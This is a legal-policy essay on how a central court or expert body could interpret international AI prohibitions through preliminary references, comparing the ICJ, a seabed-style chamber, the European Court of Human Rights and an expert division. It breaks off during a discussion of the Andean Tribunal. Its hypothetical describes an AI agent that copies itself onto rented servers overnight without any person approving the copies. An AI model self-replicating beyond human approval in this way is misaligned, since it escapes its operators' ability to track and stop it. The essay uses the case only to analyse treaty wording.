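# Referring disputed AI prohibitions to one international court: the preliminary reference model

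## AI prohibitions, rival readings and how a preliminary reference works

In a preliminary reference, a national court or regulator pauses a case and asks a central court what a shared rule means. The central court's answer, called a preliminary ruling, settles the meaning, and the national body then applies the rule to the facts. The best-known system of this kind is the European Union's. Under Article 267 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, a judge in any of the 27 member states who is unsure what an EU rule means can ask the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) in Luxembourg, and the answer applies in all of them.

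Since 2025, a campaign of scientists, former heads of state and civil-society groups has pressed governments to agree on international AI prohibitions, commonly called red lines. If governments agreed, national courts and regulators would do most of the enforcement, and eventually two of them would interpret the same words differently. A reference procedure is one remedy, but no global treaty on AI contains one, so drafters have to rely on the EU's experience, other courts that take references, and the first references on AI law.

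### What an AI red line is, and which ones bind

An AI red line is a rule that forbids an AI behaviour or use regardless of its benefits. Most AI regulation instead lets a company sell a system on conditions, such as testing or documentation. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, the founding appeal of the red lines campaign, describes red lines as prohibitions on things "too dangerous to permit under any circumstances".

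Bans on uses restrict what people may do with a system. A ban on mass surveillance, for example, forbids anyone to deploy a system for that purpose, even if the system remains capable of it. Bans on behaviours require developers to build systems that never do the forbidden thing, even when a user orders it. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, draws this distinction and treats both kinds of ban as necessary. Courts have long experience judging human purposes, which usually determine whether someone has broken a use ban, but much less experience deciding what software did and whether it did it "by itself".

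The only broad list of AI red lines that binds across several countries is Article 5 of the EU's AI Act. Eight prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives them as:

- harmful manipulation and deception
- exploitation of people's vulnerabilities
- social scoring
- prediction of individual criminal offences
- untargeted scraping of images to build facial-recognition databases
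- emotion recognition in workplaces and education
- biometric categorisation to deduce protected characteristics
- real-time remote biometric identification for law enforcement in public spaces

Several of these prohibitions have exceptions, so even this list is less absolute than the phrase "red line" suggests. In July 2026 the EU added two more points through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*. Point (ba) covers systems that generate or manipulate realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, and point (bb) covers child sexual abuse material. Both have applied since 2 December 2026. The Commission counts them as one practice, so its total is nine, although Article 5 has ten lettered points.

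The Council of Europe, a 46-member human rights organisation separate from the EU, produced the first international treaty on AI, the Framework Convention, which opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. It is not yet in force because, according to the Council of Europe, it needs five ratifications, at least three of them by the organisation's member states, and then a further three months. On 23 October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* page listed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the EU. Even if four more ratifications followed immediately, the three-month wait would delay the convention's entry into force until 2027.

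The convention also contains no red line of its own. Article 16(4), reproduced in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025), requires each party to "assess the need for a moratorium or ban" on uses that it itself considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A government that carries out the assessment and bans nothing has complied, so the essay on the OECD site overstates the convention when it describes it as including a moratorium. Article 3 leaves national defence outside the treaty and lets parties exempt activities that protect their national security. Article 23 has a conference of the parties make recommendations on disputed meanings. The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly (PACE) observed that the draft's provisions were often "very general and abstract", because the negotiators had to accommodate different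 legal traditions.

Everything else at the global level is a proposal. The Global Call, run by two non-profit organisations, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, was launched at the UN General Assembly in September 2025 and has been signed by more than 300 prominent figures. It asked governments to agree on red lines, with enforcement in place, by the end of 2026. With under four weeks left, they have not done so. The campaign suggested more modest steps for the end of the year, either a General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations or a ministerial statement launching them. The campaigners endorse no particular prohibition, but their examples include bans on AI control of nuclear launch and on AI systems that copy themselves without human authorisation. They propose enforcement through a treaty, national regulators and a technical body that would inspect systems. They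 also want an independent body to oversee implementation, but leave open whether its reading of a prohibition would bind a national court.

Talks at the United Nations are at an even earlier stage. The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in Geneva in July 2026, and the next meets in New York in 2027. Some 2,200 people from more than 100 countries attended the first, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), which reports that red lines came up in a session the organisation and a partner convened immediately afterwards. On 7 September the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, Volker Türk, called on the countries that host AI development to agree on what the technology must never do. *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Türk asking of AI governance, "where is the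 action?" On 24 November Secretary-General António Guterres told the Security Council that states should agree on common baselines for the most advanced systems. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that Guterres also repeated a call to launch negotiations on lethal autonomous weapons, which implies that those negotiations had not begun.

### One text, two readings

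In a hypothetical case, a treaty bans AI systems that "replicate autonomously", and States A and B are both parties to it. A company uses an AI agent, a program that plans and carries out tasks without step-by-step direction, to run an online service with customers in both states. The company's engineers have given the agent a standing instruction to keep the service running and rent extra servers when needed. One night a data centre fails. The agent rents servers, copies itself onto them, starts the copies and moves the customers across. No employee knows about the copies until the morning.

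A regulator in State A finds a breach of the treaty, but a court in State B reviews the same logs and finds none.

The regulator takes "autonomously" to describe the act of copying, and no person chose to make these copies or decided how many to make or where to run them. It argues that the ban exists so that people can keep track of such systems and stop them, and that if a standing instruction were enough to escape the ban, any company could do so with one line in a settings file. The court takes "autonomously" to mean without human authority, and the engineers gave their authority in advance. Ordinary cloud software already starts more copies of itself when demand rises, and the court doubts that the treaty's drafters meant to outlaw that. It adds that a rule with heavy penalties should be read narrowly. Under Article 31 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the standard guide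 to reading treaties, interpreters give a term its ordinary meaning, in context and in the light of the treaty's purpose. The regulator puts more weight on purpose and the court on ordinary meaning, so both can say that they followed Article 31.

The company must now withdraw its agent in State A but may keep running it in State B, and its competitors notice. State A's officials start to suspect State B of sheltering a violator, while State B's officials think State A has invented a prohibition that no government agreed to. The treaty now means different things in the two states, although no government has amended it.

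A better-drafted rule can still leave room for dispute. The Global Call's example is better because it would ban systems capable of replicating "without explicit human authorization", but parties could still disagree about whether an instruction to rent servers explicitly authorises a copy. According to the essay on the OECD site, self-replication can be given a clear technical definition because it involves identifiable actions, whereas "power-seeking" would be far harder to define. That comparison seems right. Engineers can establish from logs whether a program copied itself, but not whether a general instruction counts as approval of a particular copy, because that depends on what the treaty means by approval.

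The EU's newest prohibition shows the same thing in a real and much longer text. A provider that did not intend its system to produce intimate images breaks the rule only if that output is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible and the system lacks adequate safeguards to "reliably prevent" it. Under recital 12, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and prevent the output or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. If a filter stops 97 attempts in 100, a regulator who starts from the article could fine the provider, while a court that relies on the recital could clear it. In recital 4, the EU's legislators urge the Commission and national authorities to avoid "inconsistent interpretations or divergent enforcement".

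Some differences between countries are deliberate, however, and no interpreter should remove them. The ban on systems that generate child sexual abuse material has an exception where national law recognises a defence, for instance for police work. If that defence differs in scope between France and Poland, the legislators accepted the difference when they wrote the exception. A central interpreter could define the exception's scope under EU law, but each country would still decide what its own defence covers.

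The OECD-site essay suggests that policymakers, regulators and experts deal with vague prohibitions by marking out what is clearly acceptable and what is clearly unacceptable, then using case studies to shrink the grey area between them. A court that answers references would do similar work one dispute at a time, considering the facts of each case.

### The Article 267 procedure

Article 267 sends one question to Luxembourg and leaves the rest of the case at home. The sequence runs as follows.

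1. **Doubt.** A party disputes the meaning of an EU rule, or the judge notices the difficulty unprompted, and the judge concludes that the case cannot be decided without an answer.
2. **Question.** The judge writes an order for reference, which sets out the facts, the relevant law and the question. Any national court may do this. A court of last instance, whose decision nobody can appeal, must do it, subject to a few exceptions.
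3. **Stay.** The national court suspends its own case.
4. **Written stage.** The CJEU sends the question to the parties, the member states and the Commission, among others, and they have two months to file observations. A government with no stake in the lawsuit can therefore argue about the rule.
5. **Oral stage.** The CJEU may hold a hearing. If the case raises a new point of law, an Advocate General, a member of the Court who does not vote on the judgment, gives a public opinion on how the judges should answer.
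6. **Ruling.** The judges state what the rule means. The wait up to this point commonly exceeds a year.
7. **Return.** The national court resumes the case, applies the ruling to the facts and decides who wins.

In the case of the self-copying agent, the question might be whether a system "replicates autonomously" when it copies itself under a standing human instruction but no person has approved the particular copy. The central court would answer that question, and the national judge would still decide whether the engineers gave such an instruction.

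This procedure is already available for the EU's own AI prohibitions, because Article 5 of the AI Act is ordinary EU law and any national court hearing a case on it can refer questions to the CJEU. The Commission has published guidelines on the prohibited practices, but they do not bind courts, and the authoritative interpretation is for the CJEU to give.

Belgium, France, West Germany, Italy, Luxembourg and the Netherlands wrote the preliminary reference procedure into Article 177 of the treaty that founded the European Economic Community, which they signed in Rome on 25 March 1957. The treaty's rules on customs duties, cartels and the movement of workers would reach firms and citizens largely through national officials and judges, and the six governments did not plan to build a federal court system beneath the new Court. Without the procedure, their supreme courts could have interpreted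 the same rules in six different ways. The governments' 1951 coal and steel treaty already required national judges to leave to the Court any question about the validity of the Community's acts. The 1957 treaty extended the idea to questions about what Community law meant.

Pierre Pescatore, a Luxembourg lawyer who took part in the drafting, later credited the mechanism to an Italian colleague, Nicola Catalano. Italy's new Constitutional Court already worked in a similar way, with ordinary judges sending it their constitutional questions and waiting for the answer. The model also had a diplomatic advantage, because national courts kept their cases and the court in Luxembourg could not reverse their decisions. In its *Rheinmühlen* judgment of 1974, the Court said Article 177 was meant to ensure that Community law is the same in every member state in all circumstances. This depended on national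 judges choosing to refer questions, and the first reference, from an appeal court in The Hague in a competition case, arrived only in 1961.

### What a reference is not

A national judge makes a reference before giving judgment, and the CJEU has no power to quash what the national court then decides. People often confuse this with an appeal, which the losing side brings after judgment to a higher court that can overturn the result. If State B's court has already given a final judgment in favour of the company, it can no longer make a reference in that case. The question could still reach the central interpreter from State A, if the company challenges the regulator's finding before a court there, and the answer would then guide State B's courts in the next case.

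An advisory opinion is closer to a reference, because the court answers a legal question in the abstract and leaves the facts to someone else. Unlike the answer to a reference, however, an advisory opinion does not bind the body that asked for it, so State B's court could consider the opinion and still clear the company. The International Court of Justice gives advisory opinions to UN bodies, but national courts cannot request them.

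State A could also sue State B over the treaty at the International Court, if both have accepted the Court's jurisdiction. Under Article 59 of the Court's Statute, the judgment would bind only those two states, and only in that case. Neither the company nor State A's regulator would have standing. Unlike a judge's referral of a question, such a suit amounts to a public accusation that another country has broken its word, which is one reason governments hesitate to sue.

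### The choices a drafter must make

Drafters who apply the procedure to AI prohibitions must first decide whether the central interpreter will be an existing court, a new tribunal or a body of technical experts. They must then decide who may refer questions to it. Under Article 267 only courts and tribunals can, which would exclude the regulator in State A that first saw the problem in the hypothetical. Finally, they must decide when a reference becomes mandatory, because a court that prefers its own reading has little reason to ask for another.

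The treaty also needs rules for how questions are worded. Answering "Did this agent break the treaty?" would require the interpreter to judge the facts, while "What does 'autonomously' mean?" may produce an answer too general to use. Somebody has to decide whether the agent may keep running while the interpreter deliberates, since it could make many copies of itself in a year of waiting. The treaty must also specify the legal force of the answer, above all whether a ruling on a question from State A binds the courts of State B.

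The arrangement depends on states consenting to an outside interpreter, including the states where the largest AI companies are based. To get their consent, the drafter may have to accept a weaker procedure than intended. The last issue is the interpreter's accountability, which includes who appoints its members, who can correct a bad ruling, and what happens when a national court declares that the interpreter has exceeded the powers that states gave it.

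## Choosing the interpreter: an existing court, a new tribunal or an expert body

State A's regulator and State B's court can get a single answer about the self-copying agent only if the treaty names someone to give it. The drafter could choose the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's principal court in The Hague, or a regional court such as the European Court of Human Rights. The treaty could also create a specialist tribunal, as governments did for deep-sea mining, or have a body of technical experts interpret its terms. Governments and scholars have tried or debated all of these arrangements for other purposes, but applying them to preliminary references under an AI treaty is an extrapolation, based partly on arrangements that have not been put into practice.

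### The International Court of Justice

The ICJ is the obvious candidate, because it can rule on any question of international law and every UN member is already a party to its Statute. However, only states may be parties to its cases, and Article 96 of the UN Charter restricts who may ask it for an advisory opinion. The General Assembly and the Security Council may ask about any legal question. Other UN organs and specialised agencies, such as the World Health Organization (WHO), may ask only if the Assembly has authorised them, and only about questions "arising within the scope of their activities".

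Proposals to give national courts access go back to 1929, when Hersch Lauterpacht, later a judge of the ICJ, suggested that the highest national courts might consult the ICJ's predecessor on difficult points of international law. The idea returned once the European Community's procedure had proved successful, with national courts referring 1,592 questions by April 1987. Stephen Schwebel, an American judge then at the ICJ, mostly assessed other people's schemes in a 1988 article, reprinted in *Justice in International Law* (Schwebel, 1994). He found the idea "fundamentally appealing" but doubted that many governments would adopt such a scheme.

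The American Bar Association backed one such design at the urging of the law professor Louis Sohn. A national court facing a complex question of international law could refer it only if the litigants agreed. The court would write the question and send it, with the litigants' briefs, to a committee of the General Assembly. The committee would check the request against criteria set by the Assembly, such as whether courts in different countries had already read the rule differently, and would put suitable questions to the ICJ. The dispute over the agent would meet that criterion as soon as a court in State A upheld the regulator's reading. But requiring both sides to agree is a serious flaw for AI prohibitions, since a company that expects to win in State B has no reason to consent.

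An older scheme suits an AI treaty better. In 1964 Wilfred Jenks, a senior official of the International Labour Organization, sketched a clause for treaties that national courts would apply as part of their own law. A court unsure of the treaty's meaning could submit the question to the ICJ through a UN organ created for the purpose, if it undertook to treat the ICJ's opinion as a declaratory judgment (an authoritative statement of the law). The drafter of an AI treaty could copy this clause almost word for word.

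Both schemes assume that the ICJ would accept requests from an organ that merely passes on other people's questions. In 1973 it accepted one from a committee that screened challenges to judgments in employment disputes between the UN and its staff. Schwebel treated this as a helpful precedent but noted that the Court had since grown uneasy with the arrangement. The General Assembly abolished it in 1995.

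The words "scope of their activities" create another risk. In 1996 the ICJ refused to tell the WHO whether using nuclear weapons was lawful, because the agency's work concerned the health effects of such weapons, not their legality. A UN committee created only to relay questions about AI might face the same objection. The drafters could reduce this risk by having the Assembly create an organ that also administers the treaty, so that the treaty's meaning plainly falls within its work.

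Direct access for national courts would avoid this detour, but it would require amending the Court's Statute. Two-thirds of the UN's members would have to vote for the amendment and two-thirds would have to ratify it, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. Schwebel also feared that opening the Statute would invite a flood of other amendments, many of them harmful.

Shabtai Rosenne, an Israeli authority on the Court, said in a Dutch debate on the proposals that he had never found inconsistent national readings of international law to be a serious problem. That objection is weaker for AI prohibitions, because national authorities would be applying the same phrase to the same few companies, and often to the same product. Schwebel's own doubts are harder to answer. Governments might insist on approving each request before their courts could send it. The states that joined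 would mostly be those with independent judiciaries, and their courts would be consulting a bench that included judges from countries that had not joined. The screening committee might also choose questions for political reasons.

In 1999 Schwebel, then president of the ICJ, put a narrower idea to the General Assembly, and his successor, Guillaume, repeated it a year later. In *The Proliferation of International Judicial Bodies*, Guillaume (2000) suggested that other international courts should seek the ICJ's opinion through the Security Council or the Assembly, and cited the EU procedure as a model. He was worried about courts disagreeing, as two already had. The ICJ had held that the United States was responsible for the acts of the contras, a rebel force in Nicaragua, only if it had "effective control" over them. In 1999 the UN's criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia rejected that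 test and required only "overall control" by a foreign state. Both courts had to decide how much direction makes someone responsible for what others do, which is close to the question of whether a standing instruction authorises an agent's copies.

This version needs no Charter amendment, but national courts could not use it. It would help an AI treaty only if the treaty had its own tribunal, which could then refer general questions of international law to the International Court of Justice and decide AI-specific questions itself. The Yugoslav tribunal closed in 2017 without using this route.

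The ICJ would also need far more staff. Judge Gilbert Guillaume told the General Assembly in 2000 that the Court had 61 staff and a budget of slightly over $10 million a year, while the Yugoslav tribunal had about 800 staff and nearly $100 million (*Address by H.E. Judge Gilbert Guillaume*). He warned that without more help, the judges could deliberate on only two or three cases a year. Those figures are about 25 years old, but there is still a large contrast with the CJEU, which now receives more than 500 references a year.

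The judges are also generalists. The General Assembly and the Security Council, voting separately, elect the 15 judges for nine-year terms, and nobody selects them for technical knowledge. The Statute lets the Court form a chamber for a particular category of cases, so an AI chamber would need no new treaty. But Schwebel recounts that the ICJ's predecessor regularly appointed special chambers for labour and for transport cases and that neither ever sat, although the full court heard cases in both fields. The ICJ set up a chamber for environmental disputes in 1993, but no state brought it a case, and the Court stopped appointing its members in 2006. An AI chamber would probably get no cases either, unless the treaty made referral to it automatic.

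### A specialist chamber: the deep-sea mining model

The closest existing parallel to a reference procedure for AI is in the law of deep-sea mining. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea treats seabed minerals beyond national waters as the common heritage of mankind. Companies that want to explore for them sign contracts with the International Seabed Authority, a regulator in Jamaica. The convention also created the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) in Hamburg, which has a Seabed Disputes Chamber.

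If a company and the Authority disagree about a contract, either may take the dispute to commercial arbitration. Arbitrators usually decide every legal question in a case, but Article 188(2), in the convention's *Section 5. Settlement of Disputes and Advisory Opinions*, gives these arbitrators "no jurisdiction to decide any question of interpretation of this Convention". If their decision depends on the meaning of the seabed rules, they must refer that question to the Chamber, even if neither party asks, and their award must follow the Chamber's ruling.

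Under the procedure described in ITLOS's *Proceedings before the Seabed Disputes Chamber*, the arbitrators send the Chamber a precise statement of the question with the relevant documents. The Chamber's president then sets a period for written observations from the parties to the arbitration and any state that has joined the convention. A hearing follows if certain conditions are met. Kouassi (2023), in *Recap of the Third Edition of the Washington Arbitration Week*, reports that practitioners compared the mechanism with Article 267 of the EU treaty. The seabed mechanism is stricter in one respect, because most national judges in the EU may interpret EU law without referring the question to the EU's Court of Justice.

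No arbitral tribunal appears to have made such a reference. According to Kouassi, the Chamber's only decision by March 2023 was an advisory opinion from 2011, and the mechanisms for seabed disputes were "effectively untested". One reason is that commercial mining had not begun, so there was little to dispute. The route is also narrow, because arbitrators can generally hear a dispute only when the Authority acts as a party to a contract, not when it acts as a regulator (Perez Montes, 2024, *Commercial Arbitration of Deep Seabed Mining Disputes*). In the agent case, the equivalent limit would exclude the regulator's finding of a breach, which is the decision that needs a common interpretation. An AI treaty could copy the procedure in Article 188(2) but would have to apply it to a wider range of cases.

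The Chamber received its first contentious cases in 2026. Terra Daily's *Deep-sea mining firm TMC sues international regulator* reported in June that a subsidiary of the Canadian firm The Metals Company had gone to the tribunal to stop the Authority from cancelling its exploration contract. A second contractor has sued, and EJIL: Talk!'s *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (2026) discusses the Chamber's first interim measures in the two cases. Both companies went straight to the Chamber, so the cases do not test the reference mechanism, but they show that a company can argue its own case before international judges. Under an AI treaty with a similar rule, the firm that ran the self-copying agent could defend its reading of "autonomously" without relying on a government.

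The Chamber's composition is also worth copying in part. The convention's member states elect the tribunal's 21 judges, who must have recognised competence in the law of the sea, and those judges choose 11 from among themselves to serve in the Chamber for three years. All of them are lawyers, but in disputes on scientific or technical matters, Article 289 of the convention lets a court or tribunal appoint at least two experts to sit with the judges without a vote. In an AI chamber, software engineers could fill this role. They could question the company's witnesses and explain the logs during deliberations, while the judges alone decided what the treaty meant.

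A new tribunal takes a long time to build. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea began work in 1996, 14 years after governments concluded the convention that created it. An AI treaty that relied on a new tribunal would need someone else to interpret it until the tribunal opened, and by then national courts might already have settled on different readings.

### A regional court: the Oviedo request

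A drafter could save those years by using an existing court. The Council of Europe is the natural choice because it produced the Framework Convention on AI and already has the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg. An additional protocol could give that court the task of interpreting the Framework Convention.

The Council of Europe has already given an existing court a role in interpreting a treaty on another fast-moving technology. Article 29 of its 1997 convention on biomedicine, signed in Oviedo, Spain, allows the European Court of Human Rights to give advisory opinions on the convention's meaning. The government of any party may request one, as may a committee of the parties' representatives by a two-thirds majority.

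The first request came twenty years after the convention entered into force. In December 2019 the Council of Europe's Committee on Bioethics asked about Article 7, which allows doctors to treat a person with a serious mental disorder without consent, subject to "protective conditions prescribed by law". The committee asked which conditions a state's law had to include to meet the minimum standard, and whether the same conditions applied when the treatment was meant to protect other people.

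On 15 September 2021 the court declined to answer. The judges accepted that Article 29 gave them jurisdiction in principle but held that these questions fell outside it. In their view, the convention by design left states some freedom to work out the protective conditions, and a court could not fill in the details by interpreting the text in the abstract. The judges also wanted to protect their main work of deciding complaints under the European Convention on Human Rights. Patients regularly bring complaints about involuntary treatment, and an advisory opinion could have constrained the court in later cases.

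A similar request about AI could fail in the same way. Bans on mass surveillance or on facial recognition by the police overlap heavily with the right to private life, so Strasbourg judges might well refuse to interpret them outside an ordinary complaint. A ban on self-copying software overlaps much less with human rights, so the judges would have less reason to refuse a question about it, but they would also have less relevant experience.

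Another obstacle is that Article 29 provides for opinions "without direct reference to any specific proceedings pending in a court", whereas a preliminary reference arises from a pending case. The judge in State B could not have used it. An AI protocol would have to name national courts among those entitled to ask and tie each question to a pending case. It should also require the court to answer admissible questions, since Article 29 says only that the court "may" give opinions. Where negotiators have deliberately left a term vague, the protocol could list it as a matter for national law to avoid wasted requests.

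Membership is harder to fix. The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly elects one Strasbourg judge for each member state, from three candidates the state nominates. The Framework Convention is also open to countries outside Europe, which would have no judge on the court. The CJEU has a similar limit. Because the EU has ratified the Framework Convention, the convention will become part of EU law once it is in force, and the CJEU will be able to interpret it. Its interpretation would bind the EU's member states but no other party.

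### An expert body: the draft superintelligence agreement

Lawyers may be the wrong people to decide what counts as dangerous AI research. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, give most of that task to a technical body. Their draft treaty aims to stop anyone from building AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

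The drafters use numbers instead of words wherever they can, because they think numerical limits prevent disputes about "differing interpretations of qualitative language". The treaty would ban any training run (the computation that produces an AI model) of more than 10^24 operations. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) found in *International Agreements on AI Safety* that most of the treaty proposals they reviewed rely on computing thresholds, with the acknowledgement that these need regular revision as algorithms improve. One proposal would have governments meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the threshold.

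Research is harder to count. Article VIII of the draft restricts work that would "materially advance" the development of superintelligence or make the treaty harder to verify, and those words are as open to argument as "autonomously". A Research Controls division, to which every party would send a representative, would interpret them. Researchers, organisations and governments could ask the division whether a project falls inside the restricted area, and whether it is prohibited or only "controlled", meaning that a government must monitor it. The division could also change the definitions in response.

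The division would be subject to political control. An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would appoint the head of the technical body and could dismiss them at any time. The head could change the boundaries of restricted research immediately if delay would create a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it, and either country could veto it.

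Article XI sets a similar pace for disputes between governments. A state accused of a violation would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows for an explanation. If the explanation did not settle the matter, the Executive Council could adjudicate. It could order the state to give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend "protective actions", which under Article XII may include military strikes.

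This model's main attraction is speed. The company in the hypothetical might replace its agent several times in the time the EU Court of Justice takes to answer a reference. The division's members could also read the technical evidence themselves.

The draft nevertheless gives the same body the power to interpret and to amend. A researcher who received an unfavourable answer could not easily tell whether the work had always been forbidden or the division had just changed the rule. The difference matters in a criminal court because most legal systems forbid punishment under a rule that did not exist when the accused acted. A workable version would have to label each answer as an interpretation or a change, and apply changes only to later conduct.

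The division's lack of independence is a deeper problem. Its members represent governments, and the Council decides by consensus. If China accused the United States of a violation, the Council could not find against the United States unless the American member agreed. This arrangement may reflect what the two governments would accept, but it could not give a smaller state or a company confidence in a neutral interpretation.

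Greater independence could make governments less willing to join a treaty. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers a council of experts that would decide when a treaty's limits on AI could safely be relaxed. Governments that weighed unemployment against catastrophic risks differently from the council, or were more or less cautious overall, would see its judgments as a limit on their sovereignty. One alternative Finke discusses is for governments to choose narrower questions for the experts in advance. For a red line on self-copying, experts could say whether the program started a working copy without a person's involvement and leave a court to decide whether the engineers had authorised it.

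### Comparing the candidates

The table compares the four bodies. The ICJ entries assume that a UN committee forwards questions from national courts to the ICJ.

| Body | Independence | Technical knowledge | Who appoints the members | What governments control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICJ | Strong; nine-year terms | General international lawyers | UN General Assembly and Security Council | Which questions reach the judges |
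| Chamber on the seabed model | Strong; judges choose the chamber from among themselves | Specialist lawyers, with non-voting experts if needed | Treaty members elect the wider tribunal | Election of the tribunal; written observations |
| European Court of Human Rights | Strong; single nine-year terms | Human rights lawyers | Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly | Lists of candidates; requests for opinions |
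| Research Controls division | Weak; members represent governments | Potentially the highest | Each party sends one representative | Almost everything, through the Executive Council |

Independence should matter most for a red line whose breach can lead to fines or prison, because people outside government have to accept the answer as law. It is easier to give a court technical knowledge than to make a committee of government representatives independent. The best choice seems to be a small chamber of judges sitting with two or more non-voting engineers. A separate expert body could keep the technical annexes up to date and submit written observations on each question, as the European Commission submits them to the EU Court of Justice, but it could not decide what the treaty meant.

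Until such a chamber opened, the treaty could use the ICJ. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a precedent for linking a treaty body to the Court. Its Executive Council deals with most disputes, but Article XIV also lets the Council and the conference of the parties request an advisory opinion from the ICJ if the General Assembly authorises them. Scher and colleagues modelled their dispute procedure partly on Article XIV, but their Article XI contains no route to the Court. An AI treaty could restore that route and require the treaty body to forward any admissible question from a national court, which would leave less room for political screening.

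Qualified engineers may be harder to find than judges. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical researchers, and they think only a few hundred people are critical to the most advanced work. Many of the best-qualified candidates will therefore have worked for a company whose product is in dispute, or will own its shares. The treaty should require them to disclose such ties and bar them from cases that involve a recent employer. It should also let the litigants see and answer any technical advice the experts give the judges, so that no case is decided on a point that neither side had the chance to challenge.

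## Deciding who may refer: courts, regulators and bodies outside the system

National regulators will usually be the first officials to apply an AI prohibition to a real product. In the EU, market surveillance authorities enforce most of Article 5 of the AI Act, and fines for a breach can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. An authority that suspects a chatbot of harmful manipulation has to decide what counts as manipulation before any court does. Only courts and tribunals can refer questions under Article 267, so the question reaches the Court of Justice only if the company challenges the authority's decision and a judge then refers it. If the company pays the fine or withdraws the product instead, no court examines the authority's interpretation, and a regulator in another member state may adopt a different one.

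### The "court or tribunal" test

The EU treaties do not define a court or tribunal. The CJEU has built its own test since 1966, when it accepted a question from a Dutch panel that heard disputes over a benefits fund for the mining industry. It considers whether the body:

- has a basis in law
- is permanent
- has compulsory jurisdiction
- hears both sides
- applies rules of law
- is independent

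The body must also have a case pending before it, and its proceedings must lead to a decision of a judicial nature. The body's label under national law makes no difference.

Competition authorities have tested these limits because they resemble courts more than most agencies do. In the European Court of Justice case *Syfait e.a* (2005), Greek wholesalers had been buying medicines from GlaxoSmithKline and re-exporting many of them to countries with higher prices. In November 2000 the company stopped filling their orders. The wholesalers complained to the Greek Competition Commission, which asked the court whether a dominant company abuses its position by refusing orders to limit such exports. According to *Syfait case*, a note by the law firm CMS, the Advocate General concluded after some hesitation that the commission was enough like a court to refer the question.

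The judges disagreed because a minister supervised the commission and could review the lawfulness of its decisions, and its members had no particular protection against dismissal. Its president also ran the secretariat that investigated the cases. The European Commission could also take over any case, and the Greek proceedings would then end without a judicial decision.

The Greek authority had waited nearly 28 months to learn that it was not entitled to refer a question to the CJEU. Meanwhile, the wholesalers were suing in the Greek courts, and in 2006 the Athens Court of Appeal referred much the same question. The CJEU answered it in *Sot. Lélos kai Sia* in September 2008, more than five and a half years after the authority first asked. It held that a dominant company may not refuse ordinary orders as a way of stopping exports.

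The European Court of Justice also refused to answer questions from Spain's competition authority, the CNMC, in the Anesco case (*Sentencia del Tribunal de Justicia (Sala Novena)*, 2020), concluding that the CNMC was an administrative body. The CNMC was investigating a collective agreement that required cargo-handling firms leaving a port's labour pool to take on a share of the pool's dockers. The chair of the council that would decide the case also managed the directorate that had investigated it. The CNMC had opened the proceedings on its own initiative, and they would lapse if it missed an 18-month deadline. If the employers or unions appealed against its decision, it would appear in court as the defendant and could concede.

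In 1992, however, the CJEU had answered questions from Spain's earlier competition tribunal, which was separate from the office that investigated cases. Spain later merged the two functions, and as a result its competition officials could no longer refer questions to the court. A state that wants its AI regulator to qualify under a similar test would have to keep investigators and decision-makers separate from the start.

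Even that might fail under the CJEU's current approach. In 2012 the court answered a question from Austria's railway regulator after checking only how the regulator was set up. In the CityRail case, summarised in the CJEU's case-law digest for May 2022, the judges refused a question from the Czech railway regulator and explained that they must also examine what a body is doing when it asks. If the body can open cases and impose penalties on its own initiative, that points to an administrative function, even if a company's complaint started the case in question. EU law requires many regulators to be independent, but the judges held that supervising a market is still essentially administrative work.

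AI regulators would almost certainly fail this test. The AI Act requires them to act independently and impartially, but it also has them investigate on their own initiative and order products off the market. But where a country's legal system leaves fines to the courts, as Article 99 of the Act allows, the regulator has to take its case to a judge, who can refer a question before deciding on the fine.

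Austria's competition authority brings its cases before a court that can refer questions, while Spain's decides its own cases and cannot refer, although "court or tribunal" is supposed to mean the same thing throughout the EU. *National Competition Authorities and Article 267 TFEU*, a Wolters Kluwer commentary on Anesco, calls this sort of difference arbitrary. It adds that national authorities do most of the enforcement and regularly meet questions that need a common answer. Mattioli (2024) argues that EU legislation should recognise the quasi-judicial role such authorities have acquired, to support effective judicial protection.

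There is still good reason to be cautious about letting regulators refer questions, because the regulator is often also the accuser. It chooses which facts to describe and how to phrase the issue, and it may later have to use the answer to defend its decision in court. The company can comment in Luxembourg, but only after the regulator has framed the dispute.

### What happened when the Andean Tribunal let agencies ask

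The Andean Tribunal of Justice in Quito took the opposite course. It serves the Andean Community, a trade bloc of Bolivia, Colombia, Ecuador and Peru, and its reference procedure follows the EU's. Its founding treaty lets any "national judge" refer questions. In 2007 the Tribunal interpreted that term to include a Colombian agency that held judicial powers under national law. In 2014, in case 121-IP-2014, it accepted a question from the trade mark office of INDECOPI, Peru's competition and intellectual property agency.

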